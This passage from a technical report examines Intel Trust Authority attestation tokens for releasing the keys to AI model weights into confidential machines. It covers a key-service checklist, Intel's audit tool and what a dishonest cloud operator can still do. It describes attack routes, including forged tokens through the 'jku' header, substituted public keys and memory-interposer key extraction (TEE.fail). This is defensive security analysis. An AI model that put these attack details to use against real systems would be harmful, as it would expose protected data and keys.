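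Kostal and colleagues also assume that the machine's set of GPUs never changes after the customer receives it. If the cloud company adds a GPU to a running machine, the old token does not cover it, so the system must block the change or repeat the whole attestation. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This would rule out the usual way of running a large model across several GPUs, unless their traffic went through the trust domain instead.

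The draft's sample token shows why a common format will not replace a customer's own rules. The overall status, the trust domain's status and the GPU's status are all "affirming", the positive result. But the trust domain's TCB status is OutOfDate, with two Intel security advisories against it, and the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its firmware. A key service that read only the overall status would release the model's key to this machine, even though the model company's policy requires the platform to be UpToDate.

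## What does a token say, and how should a key service read it?

Intel's own tokens can also contain a good overall result when the processor is unpatched. In the composite sample that Intel documented in June 2026, NVIDIA's result for the GPUs is true, but the processor's TCB status is OutOfDate. The signature on such a token shows that Intel issued it, but the key service still has to decide whether the machine should receive the key to the model's weights.

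### The June 2026 sample, part by part

An attestation token has a header, a body and a signature, separated by dots. The header identifies the signing algorithm and key, and the body contains the claims. Intel prints only the body of the June 2026 sample, so readers can't check its signature, but a real token with these claims would have a valid one. The header values in the table come from Intel's older composite sample.

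| Claims | Value in the sample | What a key service can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `alg` and `kid`, in the header | PS384 and a key identifier | How Intel signed the token, and with which key |
| `iss` | The web address of Intel's portal | Who issued the token |
| `iat` and `exp` | 20:42:17 and 20:47:17 UTC on 16 June 2026 | The token is valid for 300 seconds |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Whether it has seen this token before |
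| `appraisal` | "default" | Intel applied no customer policy |
| `attester_runtime_data` | A public key and the nonce "aaaaa" | What the workload attached to its quote |
| `tdx_mrtd` and `tdx_rtmr1` | Two hashes | Which firmware and kernel the machine loaded |
| `tdx_is_debuggable` | false | The host cannot use debug mode to read memory |
| `attester_tcb_status` and `attester_tcb_date` | OutOfDate; 14 May 2025 | The host has missed patches |
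| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The GPUs passed NVIDIA's check |
| `verifier_instance_ids` | Five identifiers | Which parts of Intel's service handled the request, for use in an audit |

None of these claims means the machine is approved. One company could reasonably accept it for a test with public data, and another could refuse it for a model worth millions.

Thales, which sells encryption and key-management software, has a key manager that can use Intel's service to check machines running either of two encryption programs, CTE and CTE-U. A failed attestation blocks access to the encrypted data in CTE but not in CTE-U, according to Thales' guides for the two programs, both titled *Integrating with Intel® Tiber™ Trust Services and Intel TDX for Confidential Computing*.

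The June sample also helps to show which patch track Intel Trust Authority uses. Its collateral section includes a TCB evaluation data number of 21. By Intel's schedule, the standard table was still at 19 on 16 June 2026 and the early table was at 21, so the service used the early track for this token. Intel's list of claims omits this number, but a customer can read it in a token, which is easier than comparing version numbers with both tables.

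The choice of track probably changed the result. The machine's TCB date is one day after Intel published recovery 19, which suggests that the host installed those fixes but not a later set. A verifier that used the standard table that day would probably not have reported the machine as OutOfDate.

### Checking Intel's signature

By default, Intel signs tokens with PS384, an RSA signature that uses the SHA-384 hash. A client can instead ask for RS256, an older form of RSA signature that uses SHA-256, to save computation or to suit other systems. The key service should have its own list of accepted algorithms rather than use whichever one appears in the header, because an attacker can write anything in the header of a forged token.

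The header's `kid` identifies the public key that the key service needs to verify the signature. The header also contains `jku`, a link to a set of public keys, but following that link would defeat the check. An attacker could sign a forged token with its own key and link to the matching public key, and the signature would verify. Intel recommends downloading the keys from its known address and using `kid` only to pick the right one. The European service has a separate address, so the key service must use the one for its own region.

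Intel's client libraries include a function called VerifyToken for this step. Intel describes it as checking that a token has the right format and a signature from Intel. It does not check the measurements, policies or patch status, though its name could lead a developer to think it does. The description does not mention expiry, so a developer should test the function with an expired token before relying on it.

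Intel has changed the token's issuer value, `iss`. In samples from 2023 and 2024 it is the text "Intel Trust Authority", and Intel's separate token profile still gives that value. In the June 2026 sample it is the portal's web address. A key service that accepts only the old text would reject a token like the new sample. The safest approach is to request a real token from the region and interface the company will use, and accept only the exact issuer value it contains.

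Version 1 tokens put the claims about a trust domain at the top level of the body, while version 2 tokens group them under `tdx`. A program written for version 1 that looks for `tdx_is_debuggable` at the top level of a version 2 token won't find it. If the program treats a missing value as false, it will assume that debug mode is off and accept every trust domain in debug mode. A key service should refuse a token if any claim it needs is missing.

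### An earlier common format, and how long tokens last

The composite format that Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA employees proposed in 2026 had a simpler predecessor. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) defined a common set of claims for trust domains, so that tokens from Intel and from Microsoft's Azure Attestation would use the same names for the same measurements. The profile requires a signed JSON Web Token but does not specify the algorithm. It has no claims for GPUs or for the results of customer policies. The draft expired in June 2025.

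The draft prints one sample token from each verifier, both from October 2023. Intel's token is valid for 300 seconds and Microsoft's for eight hours, so a key service that reads both with the same code could get much older information from Microsoft's. The profile relies on a claim called `eat_nonce` for freshness, but Intel's sample does not contain it. Intel puts its own nonce in `verifier_nonce`, so the key service would need separate code for that check.

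A short lifetime limits when someone can present a token, but once the trust domain has the key to the weights, it can keep the key after the token expires, even if its host misses the next round of patches. A company that wants to cut off such a machine has to require repeated attestation, for example by making the software fetch the key again each time it starts. Even then, a machine that never restarts would keep the weights in memory.

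### Who requests the token?

The key-release example follows the passport model, in which the workload fetches the token and presents it to the key service. In the background-check model, the key service requests the token instead. The table compares the two models and is based mainly on Intel's *Attestation patterns* and client reference.

| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to use Intel's nonce? | Workload | Key service |
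| Who can name the policies for Intel to apply? | Workload | Key service |
| Who can tell Intel to withhold the token if a policy fails? | Workload | Key service |
| Who needs an Intel API key? | Workload | Key service |
| When must the key service contact Intel? | To download signing keys | For every request |
| Does the key service receive the quote? | Only if the workload also sends it | Yes |
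| Who decides whether to release the model's key? | Key service | Key service |

In the background-check model, the key service controls the request and has a copy of the original quote. It can keep the quote as a record or check it again with other software. However, it cannot release keys when it is unable to reach Intel.

The passport model suits a key service that has little contact with the internet. The model can still be safe if the key service checks the policy results in the token. But the workload needs access to the API key. In Intel's sample workload for TDX, the user puts the API key in an unencrypted settings file, and Intel (2024) warns that this is acceptable only for a demonstration.

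In either model, Intel's nonce limits how old the evidence can be. Intel says the nonce is valid for 120 seconds, and the workload can only produce the quote after receiving it. The quote is therefore at most two minutes old when Intel issues the token and at most seven when the token expires. The June 2026 sample has no `verifier_nonce`, so this limit does not apply to it.

Many existing key stores cannot read Intel's tokens. HashiCorp Vault, for example, has no built-in support for any remote attestation service, according to Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024). Intel's broker is designed to check the token on the store's behalf, then fetch the key and pass it to the workload. The broker works in both models. In the background-check model, it obtains a nonce from Intel and sends it to the workload, which replies with a quote and a public key. The broker then requests the token and compares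 its claims with the rules for that key.

Like any key service, the broker belongs on the model company's own premises.

### A checklist for releasing the key

Under Intel's guide, relying parties should at least verify any nonce, the signature and the expiry time, check the lists of matched and unmatched policies, and make sure that debug mode is off. A carelessly written key service could have done all this and still accepted the June 2026 sample during the five minutes it was valid, because the sample has no Intel nonce to verify and no unmatched policies, and its debug flag is false.

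Intel wrote this guide in 2023, before the service supported GPUs, and the minimum does not cover patch status or the public key. The model company's key service needs a longer list:

1. Verify the signature, with a key from Intel's known address. Without this step, the cloud company could write its own token and fill in the approved measurements.
2. Check the issuer and the expiry time. Otherwise the cloud company could present a token from before the latest patches, when the machine's status was still UpToDate. The clocks must also agree, because an error of five minutes is as long as the token's whole life. Thales tells its customers to synchronise the clocks of the key manager, the client and Intel's server.
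3. Check that the token contains the random nonce that the key service sent for this request. Otherwise someone could reuse a token that the workload had requested for another purpose. The June sample does not name an intended recipient, so any service that received it could pass it on. The danger is greatest with a service that grants access to whoever holds the token. The sample's "aaaaa" would fail this check unless the key service had sent exactly that.
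4. Take the workload's public key from the token, and ignore any other key in the request. If the key service accepted a key from elsewhere in the message, the cloud company could attach its own public key to a genuine token and decrypt the weights. Intel returns a binary key in `attester_held_data` and a key in JSON format in `attester_runtime_data`.
5. Require `tdx_is_debuggable` to be present and false. In debug mode the host could read the weights from memory, even with the approved software running.
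6. Accept only the patch statuses on the company's own list. Otherwise the host could use a known flaw to break the protection that every other check relies on. The June sample fails here if the company requires UpToDate. It would also fail the 210-day age limit, because its TCB date was 398 days old. The key service can also require a minimum evaluation number, to make sure that Intel used a recent table.
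7. Find the company's policy among the matched policies, and compare both its identifier and its hash with saved values. Without this step, the cloud company could run its own program in a genuine trust domain, attach that program's public key and pass all the earlier checks. The identifier alone would not reveal an edited policy. The June sample fails because it lists no policies.
8. Check the GPU result, the number of GPUs and the tests for each one, unless the policy in step 7 already includes them. Otherwise the trust domain could decrypt the weights correctly and then send them to a GPU that does not protect them.

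Only step 7 checks which software is running. If a company doesn't use a policy, it has to compare `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr1` and any other measurements itself. If it does, it can get the policy's hash from a test request and save it.

Step 4 is more complicated on Azure because `attester_runtime_data` contains the paravisor's own public keys, including one for encryption. A key service that used the first encryption key it found could encrypt the model's key for Microsoft's software. The key service should instead look for the workload's key in `attester_held_data`, or in `attester_user_data` if the key is in JSON format.

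The statuses in step 6 are a good reason for a key service to list the statuses it accepts instead of those it refuses. Intel's token profile lists Revoked as a possible value, but its main page on tokens does not. A key service that refused only the bad statuses on the main page could therefore accept a revoked platform.

If every check passes, the key service encrypts the model's key. Intel's broker generates a temporary AES key, encrypts the model's key with it, encrypts the AES key with the workload's RSA public key, and sends both encrypted keys. The software in the trust domain decrypts the AES key with its private key, then uses the AES key to decrypt the model's key.

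### A published example that checks too little

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses Intel's broker to release a key for an encrypted AI model and gives instructions for a trust domain on Azure. Knoll works for Intel. In the demonstration, once the broker has released the key, the model estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from one set of sample health data.

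The draft says the broker's policy requires TDX and current patches, but the policy it prints requires only TDX and sets `enforce_tcb_upto_date` to false. If the setting does what its name suggests, an OutOfDate machine like the one in the June sample would get the key.

The printed policy also contains no measurements. As written, it appears to accept any trust domain that can get a token from Intel, including one running software the cloud company chose. An older SGX example from Intel also switches off the patch requirement, but it at least lists the approved enclave and its author. Elsewhere in their draft, Bartock and colleagues say a relying party may require specific measurements, so the problem is in the example, not their general advice.

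The draft also calls the same demonstration a passport flow in one place and a background-check flow in another. It is a passport flow, because the workload fetches the token and sends it to the broker. Bartock and colleagues call it a background check because the broker enforces the policy, but a relying party makes the final decision in both models. The background-check label could mislead readers into thinking that the broker requested the token and controlled its nonce and policies.

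NIST accepted comments on the draft until July 2026. Anyone who adapts the example should add the approved measurements and turn on the patch requirement before using it to protect a real model.

### Confidential Space, Azure Attestation clients and SecretVM

In Google's Confidential Space, a container can request a token from Google's verifier or Intel's, each at its own local address. Intel's token for this platform is compatible with Google's. Intel explains that Confidential Space needs tokens in the OpenID Connect format, a standard way of proving identity online. Existing access control systems for data can read this format, so a customer may not need to build a key service that understands attestation.

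Google Cloud's token has an `aud` claim, which names the intended recipient, so a service that checks it can reject a token meant for someone else. A service reading the June 2026 sample could not do this. Google's token also contains the hash of the container, so a relying party can check the application directly.

The patch status in Google's token is less useful than the one in Intel's. Google Cloud says the status shows that the TDX version was current when Google began to roll out its firmware, but does not guarantee that Google's machines have kept up with Intel's requirements since then. A customer who chose Intel as the verifier should therefore make sure its access system accepts only Intel's tokens. If the system accepted both, the container could present whichever gave the better result.

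Intel also provides an adapter for applications written for Microsoft's Azure Attestation. Intel signs the adapter's tokens with RS256 so that these applications can read them, but a key service that accepts only PS384 would reject them. The adapter doesn't change an application's own checks, so an application that checked only Microsoft's signature would now check only Intel's.

SCRT Labs added Intel Trust Authority to its SecretVM product in May 2026. SecretVM runs customers' software in trust domains, and anyone can now get an Intel token from each of them on request. SCRT Labs' *Verification by Default* (2026) explains that the report data in each token contains the fingerprint of the machine's TLS certificate. TLS encrypts ordinary web connections, and the certificate identifies the server.

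The fingerprint helps a user detect a server that presents another machine's token. Suppose a user wants to send private data to a model on SecretVM but reaches an attacker's server instead. The attacker could fetch a genuine token from a real SecretVM and show it to the user. If the user compares the fingerprint in the token with the certificate on the connection, the two will not match. The attacker could forward the whole connection to the real machine, but then it could not read the data. CENSUS used the same method to tie its connection to a trust domain. In both cases, the user also has to check the measurements of the software that holds the certificate's private key.

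By default, SecretVM uses an API key and an appraisal policy from SCRT Labs. Customers can add their own policies, and the machine then returns a token for each. The default is convenient, but a user who accepts it relies on rules that the service's operator wrote. Intel refuses a token to a machine that fails the policy only if the request includes the PolicyMustMatch option. The SecretVM documentation doesn't mention this option and describes meeting the policy as a condition for getting a token, so users still need step 7 of the checklist.

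## Can a customer check the verifier itself?

Every check on the key service's list depends on Intel having examined the evidence correctly. Intel's signature doesn't prove that it did, because a faulty or hijacked copy of the service would sign its tokens with the same key. CENSUS warned that a customer who accepts a token without comparing it with the original quote is trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. CENSUS considered this risk more than theoretical because it had found a bug during its own tests, which it reported to Intel. It called the bug non-malicious but did not describe it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was.

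Intel offers a procedure for auditing individual tokens, called Faithful Verification. Intel calls a token "faithful" if genuine Intel Trust Authority services produced it inside attested TEEs.

### From startup record to audit

Intel Trust Authority consists of several small programs, called microservices, that each handle part of a request. Intel runs the ones that help produce a token in SGX enclaves. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) describes the procedure:

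1. When a microservice starts, Intel collects a quote from its enclave, the collateral for checking that quote, and the requirements that enclaves must meet at the time. Each running copy, or instance, has its own ID.
2. Intel saves this record in a database backed by a ledger, a type of record designed to make later changes detectable.
3. Intel releases "protected assets" only to instances that meet the requirements. It does not list these assets, but the key that signs tokens is presumably one of them.
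4. In every token, Intel lists the IDs of the instances that handled the request, under `verifier_instance_ids`.
5. To audit a token, a customer gives it to the Faithful Verification tool, a Linux command-line program. The tool requests a report from Intel with the record of each instance.
6. The tool checks the quotes with DCAP and collateral from PCS, without using Intel Trust Authority. It also compares each enclave's measurements with Intel's list of permitted measurements.

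Intel keeps the records for two years, and during that time customers can find their old tokens in the Intel portal's list of past requests. They cannot audit tokens older than that, so a company that may need the evidence for longer, for example in a legal dispute, would need to export the reports while they are available.

Intel signs the tool and explains how to check the signature. However, the certificate used for this check comes in the same zip file as the program, and the instructions don't include checking who issued it. Someone who replaced the whole zip file could include their own certificate, and the signature would still verify. A careful customer would also confirm that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

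### Intel's sample report

Intel's sample report dates from February 2023, before the service launched, and covers three instances. Intel does not explain what each one does, so the second column is based on their names.

| Microservice | Likely job | Start of its permitted MRENCLAVE | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `appraisal-service` | Tests evidence against policies | A2Ew | 0.5.3 |
| `quote-verification-service` | Checks a quote's signatures and certificates | Hd+9 | 0.5.2 |
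| `tee-caching-service` | Stores data for reuse, probably collateral | zLI2 | 0.5.2 |

The record for each instance contains its SGX quote, the time it registered and the version of the permitted list that applied then. The list has six entries, which cover the three services in the table, the controller that issues audit reports, a policy service and the adapter for Azure Attestation clients. Each entry gives an MRENCLAVE, an MRSIGNER and a version. The printed parts of the six MRSIGNER values match, which suggests that Intel signs all the enclaves with one key.

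The tool labels an instance faithful if its quote is valid and its measurements match the list. In the sample output, all three instances pass both tests. The tool also checks a quote from the enclave that issued the report.

The three instances registered on 2 February and Intel generated the report on 7 February, so a quote can be several days older than a token. Intel says the report proves that each enclave matched the expected policy "at the exact time the token was generated". This claim is reasonable for MRENCLAVE, which cannot change while an enclave runs. But a quote from startup cannot show whether an attacker later exploited a flaw in the running program, or whether the server had missed a patch by the time Intel issued the token.

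### An audit that fails

In Intel's example of a failed audit, the quote from the reporting enclave is valid and all three microservices match the permitted list. But the check of each microservice's own quote ends with error code 0xe022, so the tool reports that none of the three is faithful.

All three have the same error, so the cause may be a shared problem with certificates or collateral rather than three separate intrusions. The tool's page has no explanation of the code and no next steps for the customer. According to the page, if a firewall or proxy blocks the connection to PCS, the tool may seem to hang until someone stops it. A company that runs audits automatically should therefore set a time limit and treat an unfinished audit as a failure.

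The failing example also contains the status SW_HARDENING_NEEDED, which the tool does not count as an error. Intel says it has made the software changes that this status calls for, but customers cannot check this because they cannot see the code.

### What a passing audit proves

If a token passes the audit, the customer knows that the instance IDs in it belong to enclaves with permitted measurements, running on processors that Intel certified. This helps against realistic threats, such as an intruder replacing the appraisal service with a version that approves every machine. The replacement would have a different MRENCLAVE, so the audit would fail unless the intruder could also change the list of permitted measurements. The same applies to an Intel engineer who can install software on the servers but cannot approve new measurements.

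A token can pass the audit even if the approved code does not work correctly. If the bug that CENSUS reported was in one of these enclaves, the affected tokens would have passed the audit, because the faulty build was the approved one.

The audit also does not prove that the enclaves listed in a token issued it. The instance IDs are ordinary text, so anyone with a copy of the signing key could forge a token that lists the IDs of genuine instances. The tool would then check those instances, and they would pass. Intel could prevent this by using the 64 bytes of report data in each enclave's report to tie the signing key to the enclave. It does not say what its microservices put there, and the sample report has no separate field for the signing key. Customers therefore have to trust Intel's statement that it releases protected assets only to approved enclaves, and assume that no other copy of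 the key exists.

Intel also supplies almost everything that the audit relies on:

| Part of the audit | Who supplies it | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit tool | Intel | Export the report and check its quotes with other software |
| Code in the enclaves | Intel, which also signs it | Very little without the source |
| List of permitted measurements | Intel | Save each version and look for changes |
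| Certificates for the SGX keys | Intel | Check the chain, which ends at Intel |
| Patch tables and revocation lists | Intel | Read them and check Intel's signature |
| Ledger and audit report | Intel | Save the reports |

Deshpande and Yeluri argued for the service on the principle that "a single entity should not control all parts of a transaction". Faithful Verification does not meet that standard, because Intel could sign an enclave that produced false tokens, add its measurement to the list and pass its own audit.

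The Intel certificates in the table add little to what customers already have to trust, because anyone who relies on a TDX quote depends on certificates from Intel. The private code, list and ledger do add to it, because a customer who checked quotes with DCAP would not have to trust them. Intel could make all three easier to check without changing its hardware.

### Is the source code public?

Intel appears not to have published source code or a reproducible build for the service's enclaves. A customer can read an MRENCLAVE in the audit report but cannot find out what the program with that measurement does.

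Intel does publish code for use on the customer's side. Its command-line tool for managing policies and API keys is open source, and Intel (2024) released its Go client library under the BSD-3-Clause licence, which allows almost any use. Intel's DCAP is also open source and does much the same job as the quote-verification microservice, but Intel does not say whether the microservice uses the same code.

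In Intel's *A Trust Service Startup Inside the Chip Company*, a profile from before the 2023 launch, chief architect Raghu Yeluri recalls that Intel consulted a couple of dozen potential customers and that a few of the companies it spoke to suggested open-sourcing the whole service. His team thought Intel could open-source the core attestation functions, but that the product would succeed only as a ready-made service that someone operated at scale. This is a good reason for Intel to run the service, but it doesn't explain why Intel keeps the code private, since a company can operate a service and publish its source.

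Reproducible builds would probably be practical here. CENSUS rebuilt another Intel SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, and its measurement matched. The version labels in the sample report end in strings such as `b3027a6`, which look like references to particular versions of the source code. If so, Intel can already trace each measurement to its source code, but outsiders have no public repository where they can look up the references.

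Most customers would never rebuild an enclave themselves. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of reproducible builds for TEEs, notes that auditing and compiling source code takes more time and expertise than most end users have. It describes a collaborative model in which they can rely on a wider community's checks. If the appraisal service's source were published, a security company or university could examine it once and publish the measurement of that version. Every customer could then look for that value in their own audit reports.

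### Have outsiders reviewed the service?

According to the same profile, Intel held several internal reviews and hackathons and brought in outside experts to "completely tear this thing apart, line by line of code". The profile does not include the experts' names or findings. It describes a beta version, before Intel added support for GPUs, TPMs and the current policy format.

No outside review of the enclaves' code appears to be public. Intel mentions neither a review nor a release of the service's source code in its release notes from August 2023 to November 2025. NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space, which can use Intel's service as its verifier. CENSUS tested the service as a customer, by submitting quotes and examining the tokens. Such testing can reveal wrong results, but it cannot rule out a flaw that appears only with unusual evidence.

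The contract makes further research harder. In its June 2025 service agreement, Intel (2025) forbids customers to reverse engineer the service or try to obtain its source code, except where the law overrides the ban. It also treats reports and other information associated with the service as Intel's confidential information, unless the customer has a separate non-disclosure agreement with Intel that applies instead. Customers must get a written confidentiality agreement from any contractor before the contractor uses the service on their behalf.

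These terms seem to prevent customers from sharing their reports freely, which could hinder a simple defence against a dishonest verifier. If Intel used a special enclave for just one customer, that customer's report would contain an unusual measurement, but the customer would notice only by comparing it with other customers' reports.

### Can anyone else check the ledger?

A ledger is useful to outsiders only if they can inspect it, or at least get proof that a given record is in it. Intel doesn't describe any public access to its ledger. The sample report contains copies of records but no proof that they came from the ledger or that nobody has changed them since.

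The quotes protect part of each record, because nobody can alter a measurement in a quote without invalidating the signature. The registration time is outside the quote, and an SGX quote does not contain a timestamp, so a customer cannot tell whether Intel recorded an instance when it started or later.

Even the audit report is not open to everyone, because Intel (2025) requires an API key for all its programming interfaces, including the one for audit reports. In the passport model, a key service can verify tokens without an API key, so it would need one just for audits. Intel also does not say whether one customer can audit a token issued to another. This matters to users of SecretVM, whose tokens are requested with SCRT Labs' API key by default.

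Microsoft's Azure confidential ledger gives its users more to check. According to Microsoft, they can authenticate the servers that hold the ledger by confirming that each one runs in a genuine SGX enclave and that its MRENCLAVE matches the expected code. A similar arrangement at Intel would let customers confirm which program maintains the records, but they would still need published source code to know what that program does.

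*TrustMee* (2026) is a research design in which the hardware maker writes and signs a small verification program, and the attester sends the program or a reference to it with its evidence. The verifier measures this program, runs it in a sandbox, and includes its identity in the signed result. A relying party can then reject results from code it has not approved, without asking the verifier's operator for a report. The relying party must still trust the verifier's own software to measure the program correctly.

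### Does the audit cover GPU results?

The documentation for Faithful Verification dates from June 2024, when GPU attestation was still a preview, and the permitted list in its older sample has no GPU service. The composite token Intel documented in June 2026 lists five instance IDs, while the sample audit has three instances. The extra two might belong to services that handle GPU evidence, but the token gives only the IDs. A customer could find the service names by running the tool on its own composite token.

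Intel says that all the microservices involved in generating a token run in TEEs, so the audit should cover Intel's part of the GPU check, but it does not cover NRAS. At best, the customer learns that an approved Intel enclave received NVIDIA's result and copied it into the token, so the audit would still pass if NRAS had wrongly accepted a GPU.

The sample report also has no field for NVIDIA's signed token, so a company that wants to check Intel's copy of the result still has to request its own token from NRAS. If Intel used its local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead of NRAS, Intel's service would compare the measurements itself, and the audit could cover that code too.

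### What can a customer do after a failed audit?

Intel describes the tool as optional, and the example key service releases keys without waiting for an audit. A trust domain may therefore have had the key to the model's weights for months before its token fails an audit.

The customer should first stop releasing keys for similar tokens and save the token, the audit report and any original quote. If it has the quote, as it may in the background-check model, it can verify the quote with DCAP and compare the measurements and the public key with the approved values. It should use collateral saved from the time of the release, if it has any, because newer patch tables could change the result. If everything matches, the key probably went to the right software, even though something was wrong with Intel's service.

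Without the quote, the company cannot rule out that its key went to an attacker. It can encrypt the weights again with a new key so that the old key won't open future copies, but this doesn't protect copies that someone has already decrypted. The company would have to train a new model to make the stolen weights worthless.

The company could also find it difficult to recover its losses from Intel. Under the service agreement, Intel provides the service "AS IS", without a warranty, and accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the information in it.

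It would be safer to run the audit before releasing the key. The five minutes before a token expires may be enough, though Intel does not say how long an audit takes. The key service would then depend on the audit interface and PCS for every release. Since an instance can run for days, the key service could save the IDs of instances that have passed and run the tool only when a new ID appears. Intel does not describe this use, so a customer would have to test it first.

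Verifying the quote separately, as CENSUS recommended, is still the most direct way to test Intel's result. It can reveal an error in approved code, which Faithful Verification cannot. Doing this for every request would remove much of the service's convenience, but a customer could check a random sample, or only the requests that release its most valuable keys.

### What ISO 27001 adds

Faithful Verification does not cover the people and procedures behind the service. Intel staff approve new measurements, handle the signing keys and decide who may install software. A separate company, SGS, issued Intel's ISO 27001 certificate, which deals with the risks this creates. The certificate is therefore the main outside evidence about the part of the service that enclaves cannot protect.

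The certificates give few details. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2023) covers Intel's information security management system for what was then called Project Amber. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025), the fourth issue, covers the system for protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of the attestation services. Both list Intel's headquarters in Santa Clara and a development lab in Folsom, California. Neither lists a data centre, so a customer cannot tell from them where the enclaves run or who operates the site.

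The certificates also do not show whether SGS looked at how Intel approves measurements for the permitted list. Each refers to a Statement of Applicability, where a company records which of the standard's security controls it uses. The 2025 certificate refers to the version dated 10 September 2025. A customer with a lot at stake could ask Intel for this document and a summary of the audit's findings, particularly on signing keys and changes to the list.

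Even a thorough ISO audit would not replace a review of the code. An auditor could, for example, confirm that two people must approve every release and still miss that the released program accepts a forged quote.

The 2025 certificate was valid until 4 September 2026. No later certificate appears to be public, although Intel still advertised the certification on its product page in December 2026. Intel may well have renewed it, but a customer who needs the certification for its own compliance should ask for the current certificate.

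## What can a dishonest cloud operator no longer do, and what can it still do?

Suppose that Intel's service works correctly and that the cloud company wants the model company's weights. The cloud company owns the servers, runs the hypervisor and employs the people who can open the racks. Because it doesn't control the verifier, some ways of cheating are closed to it, but the most serious remaining one involves attaching a small device to a server's memory.

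### Cheating with its own verifier

Microsoft said it would offer its own verifier "as standard" with TDX machines on Azure. A customer who uses that verifier gets "self-attestation" by the infrastructure provider, as Deshpande and Yeluri call it in *Advancing Confidential Computing with Intel’s Project Amber*.

A dishonest cloud operator that runs its own verifier could sign a false attestation token. It cannot forge an Intel Trust Authority token because it does not hold Intel's signing key, so customers are protected from such forgery as long as their key service accepts only Intel's tokens.

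The cloud company could also apply a lenient policy and truthfully report that a machine had passed, without ever testing for debug mode or missing patches. Intel explains in its guide for hosts that any party can verify a quote and choose which checks to make. With Intel's service, the customer writes the policy, and the key service can detect a substituted policy from the policy hash in the token.

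A dishonest operator could give old collateral to a verifier that relies on the operator's cache. Azure keeps a cache of Intel's collateral that attestation services and Azure's own machines can use, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management*. Intel Trust Authority obtains its patch tables itself, so the operator cannot give it old ones. The host may still supply the PCK certificate that accompanies the quote, but an old certificate would not help the operator, because the lower version numbers would make the machine look worse.

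### What the operator still controls

Even with an honest verifier, the cloud company can do the following to a trust domain:

| What the operator can do | What the customer's checks can detect |
|---|---|
| Refuse to run the trust domain, or cut its connection to Intel | No token arrives, so the key service releases nothing; the customer cannot tell sabotage from an outage |
| Delay Intel's patches | The TCB status and date show the delay once Intel has published a recovery |
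| Supply malicious firmware | A fixed MRTD reveals a later change, but not whether the first version was honest |
| Put its own software layer under the customer's operating system | MRTD identifies the layer, but not what it does |
| Give the trust domain an old copy of its disk | dm-verity detects this for a read-only disk; for other data, the software needs its own check |
| Observe how the trust domain uses memory | Nothing in the token; the customer can only approve software written to resist this |

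TDX does not try to stop a cloud operator from refusing service. Intel says in its white paper on the design that TDX helps the cloud provider keep its role of managing resources. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for attesting large AI models with TDX and GPUs, also leaves denial of service out of scope. Denial of service would take the model company's service offline but would not expose its weights.

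If the provider refuses to cooperate, the customer could move the workload to another cloud and keep the same verifier, but would need new reference values for that cloud's firmware.

On Azure, the extra software layer is the paravisor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that Microsoft's paravisor was not open source until the company introduced OpenHCL, so outsiders could not derive its expected measurement. A customer can now read the OpenHCL code, but must still match a build of it to the measurement on its own machine.

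The paravisor creates a second difficulty. Without one, a verifier can compare some of the virtual TPM's measurements with those in the TDX quote. But according to Rezabek and colleagues, the two sets cover different components when a paravisor is present, so the verifier cannot match them. The only remaining link between them is the virtual TPM's signing key, which the paravisor itself puts in the quote.

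A hostile hypervisor may also learn secrets without reading memory directly. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks that infer them from the way a protected machine runs. Intel also acknowledges, in a technical paper on memory protection, that a mechanism that stops outside software from attacking protected memory through the cache can itself reveal which 64-byte line of memory a program is using (Intel (2026)). If the addresses a program uses depend on a key, this can expose the key. Developers can avoid this by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, but the quote does not show whether they have.

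### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor. The attacks exploit the fact that Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result until the key changes. Someone watching the connection cannot read the data directly but can recognise when it repeats.

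The table shows the Intel hardware involved in each study.

| Study | Intel hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX on third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory | Extracted protected data; could also corrupt or replay memory |
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory | Extracted SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeons with DDR5 memory | Extracted a PCK from an UpToDate machine, which allowed forged SGX and TDX quotes |

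The device used in the Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university behind the work. The attack also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025). In a separate article, The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's researchers as saying that the keys they stole let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected.

TEE.fail is the most relevant attack here because it worked against TDX. In *TEE.fail*, a summary of their work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a fully patched TDX system. They built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They tested fifth-generation Xeons, but Intel's announcement about the study, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research also applies to fourth-generation Xeons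 and Xeon 6. Intel supports TDX only on these three generations.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a thief who breaks into a data centre, but a cloud company already controls the software on its hosts.

Chuang and colleagues then used the stolen key to attack real systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX so that its users do not have to trust the machines' operators. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit from advance knowledge of transactions without detection. They also attacked applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in trust domains. In that attack, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and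 ran the workload without TEE protection.

Protecting Intel's attestation keys would not fully solve the problem. In another test, the researchers took a private key from an enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. They used that key to obtain the network's master key without forging a quote.

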